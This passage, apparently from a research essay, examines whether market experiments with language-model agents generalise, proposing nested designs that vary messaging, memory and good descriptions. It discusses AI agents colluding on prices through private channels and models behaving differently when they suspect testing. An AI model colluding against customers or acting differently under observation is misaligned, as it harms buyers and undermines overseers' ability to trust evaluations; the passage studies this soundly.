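Guala and Mittone, in *Experiments in Economics*, reject Smith's first answer. They argue that an economic theory can't list all the conditions under which it works, so a factor left out of both the theory and the experiment may still affect the result. For example, auction theory has no term for whether a bidder has read the solution in a textbook or suspects it is being tested, yet both can change a language model's behaviour.

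Guala and Mittone accept that adding realistic details to a single experiment makes its results harder to interpret. They propose a series of experiments, much as drug trials progress from animals to patients. The series starts with a bare version, and each later experiment adds a feature of a particular real market that might stop the result from carrying over, to see whether it does. Julian Reiss, a philosopher at Durham University, goes further and argues that thinking in terms of internal and external validity encourages bad reasoning. He wants researchers to focus on evidence about the real system that interests them.

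Researchers disagree about whether such a series can ever establish external validity. Jones (2011) argued in *External validity and libraries of phenomena* that Guala's views were unjustified and could seriously damage experimental economics. Guala replied in *The Role of Experiments in Economics* (2014), defending his account, including the claim that laboratory experiments cannot test external validity. If he is right, a more elaborate vending simulation can rule out particular reasons why agents might behave differently in a real shop, but only evidence from real shops can confirm that they behave the same.

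### The case for realism

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that money is only one influence on people in a laboratory. They name five others: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. They express the basic idea as

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

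A person's satisfaction U from an action a is the sum of a moral part M and a financial part W. Both depend on the stakes v, but only the moral part depends on social norms n and on scrutiny s. If a choice has no moral side, M drops out, and scrutiny should make no difference.

An experiment with sports-card dealers illustrates the effect of scrutiny. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more. At a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them, there was little connection between price and quality unless a dealer's reputation was at stake.

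Test awareness is the nearest equivalent of scrutiny for a language model. If the analogy holds, test awareness should affect price-fixing and the treatment of customers more than bids in a second-price auction, where no choice is morally better than another. Simple auctions would then be a fairly safe way to study bidding skill, while results about collusion would need more checking in realistic settings. No one has tested this prediction across the eight environments.

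Levitt and List also warn about short experiments. In one real workplace, an unexpected gift made employees work harder, but only for a few hours. A five-round market could likewise miss agreements that take months to form or collapse.

Agents are also selected differently. Researchers often choose models for their price or availability, whereas a business will tend to keep the agents that make money. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini not to collude, it charged barely more than cost, and a shop would probably replace an agent that did this. Other businesses also adapt to agents' weaknesses. Levitt and List note that health clubs and bookmakers profit from their customers' predictable mistakes, and a restaurant could do the same if it discovered that shopping agents usually accept the first proposal.

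List's recent paper rejects such arguments as a reason to abandon the laboratory. Researchers in a laboratory can enforce the conditions needed to identify a cause, while those running an experiment in a working market have to show that the market provides most of them. List accepts that more control may make a single study less natural, but he considers internal and external validity complements across a whole research programme, because the reliability and breadth of an answer each make the other more valuable. Levitt and List's article also noted that generalisability may not matter in a first test of a theory.

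*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) criticises research on groups of language models for neglecting multi-agent systems, a field that has studied interacting programs since the 1980s. It identifies four weaknesses. Developers train most models to answer users, not to deal with other agents. Researchers build environments around language models and text, which makes it hard to include other kinds of agent. Agents usually act in a fixed sequence or all at once, and in a literature of more than 1,400 papers, the review found only 22 that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting at independent times. Of over 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour (behaviour that arises only when agents interact), few defined a clear way to measure it.

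Smith's simple market has clear measures of success, while the more realistic Vending-Bench Arena gives only a final balance and a collection of striking messages. But simple markets usually control who acts when, so they can miss effects of timing, such as agents' preference for the first proposal in Magentic Marketplace.

La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing view that developers can coordinate agents through fixed procedures, without training them to be social. Markets offer some support for this. Gode and Sunder's random traders could not reason about anyone else, yet they achieved 99 percent efficiency. Gemini achieved 100 percent in Chupilkin's call market, where the program matches the orders. Social skills probably matter more when agents have to find partners, negotiate in words or maintain an agreement.

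### When a simple market is hard to interpret

A simple environment can still produce ambiguous results. Agrawal and colleagues' market has only ten traders and one good, but any price from $80 to $100 is competitive, so its price level can't show whether sellers are colluding.

An experiment may also offer too few alternatives. In the dictator game, a person receives, say, $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger. Many people give a substantial amount, but they gave little when Bardsley and List, in separate experiments, also let them take money from the stranger. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the original game, but it is in the middle of the range when people can also take up to $10. Generosity in the original game may therefore be partly a response to the choices available. Language models may respond to the available range too, since every Claude agent in Lee's pricing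 game opened at exactly the middle of the permitted prices.

Sellers with a private channel can likewise only write to their rivals or stay silent. Researchers could also let them report a proposal to the exchange or advertise to buyers. If far fewer sellers then proposed minimum prices, the original experiment would have overstated their interest in price-fixing.

### Adding one feature at a time

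Levitt and List recommend nesting experiments inside one another and comparing the results, which is close to Guala and Mittone's series. Smith's first market is a good starting point for AI agents. It has a single competitive price, $2.00, and Struski and colleagues have published code for running it. Researchers can also calculate what a sellers' cartel would do, assuming that the sellers with the lowest costs supply the goods:

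| Price | Units sold | Sellers' total profit | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 6 | $3.75 | 100% |
| $2.25 | 5 | $5.00 | 100% |
| $2.50 | 4 | $5.50 | 93% |
| $2.75 | 3 | $5.25 | 80% |

A perfect cartel would sell four units at $2.50, raising the price by a quarter but losing only 7 percent of the surplus. By contrast, GPT-5.4's first round stalled, averaging 2.6 trades at $2.00 with an efficiency of 47 percent. Looking at price, trades and efficiency together therefore helps distinguish collusion from slow bargaining.

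In the basic market, agents see their own value or cost and the current offers, but they can't exchange messages and have no record of earlier rounds. Researchers run the same market with random traders, and the difference in results shows what the language models contribute beyond the trading rules.

Sellers trade under three conditions. In the first, they write no messages. In the second, they write messages, but the program replaces them with neutral text before delivery. In the third, their messages reach rivals unchanged. If prices are higher in the second condition than in the first, writing about prices is enough to change a seller's own behaviour. Any further rise in the third comes from reading rivals' messages. Agrawal and colleagues' comparison combines these two effects.

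**Memory.** Agents now receive a record of earlier rounds, including any messages. Researchers need to add it both with and without the message channel, because memory could have opposite effects in the two cases. Suppose the average prices were as follows:

| | No memory | Memory | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $2.20 | $2.10 | −$0.10 |
| Messages | $2.25 | $2.40 | +$0.15 |

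Here memory helps traders find the competitive price when they can't communicate, but helps sellers maintain an agreement when they can. It lowers prices by $0.10 in the first case and raises them by $0.15 in the second, a difference of $0.25. Researchers who added memory only to the market with messages would see only the increase and might wrongly conclude that memory always raises prices.

The researchers now describe the unnamed good in words, for example as a small bicycle lamp. At first, each buyer's instructions still state what the good is worth, so any change in behaviour comes from the description. Next, the instructions describe the buyer's needs in ordinary language, and the agent has to work out the value. The researchers still know each buyer's value, and the competitive price is still $2.00. Any further loss of surplus comes from agents misjudging what their owners want, which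 explained most of the shortfall in Project Swap.

Three versions of the messages, two of memory and three of the good make 18 combinations. Running ten markets for each would require up to 270,000 trading decisions under Struski and colleagues' rules. Call markets need only one decision per trader in each round, or 19,800 in total, and prevent agents from stalling over one-cent steps. Researchers could run all the combinations as call markets first, then repeat the most informative ones as continuous double auctions to check whether the results depend on the trading rule.

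Richer descriptions might also make the market look less like a test, which could change agents' behaviour for reasons unrelated to the goods. To check, researchers could tell half the agents in each version that they are in an experiment. If this changes prices in the lamp market but not in the basic one, the agents in the basic market may have already recognised the test.
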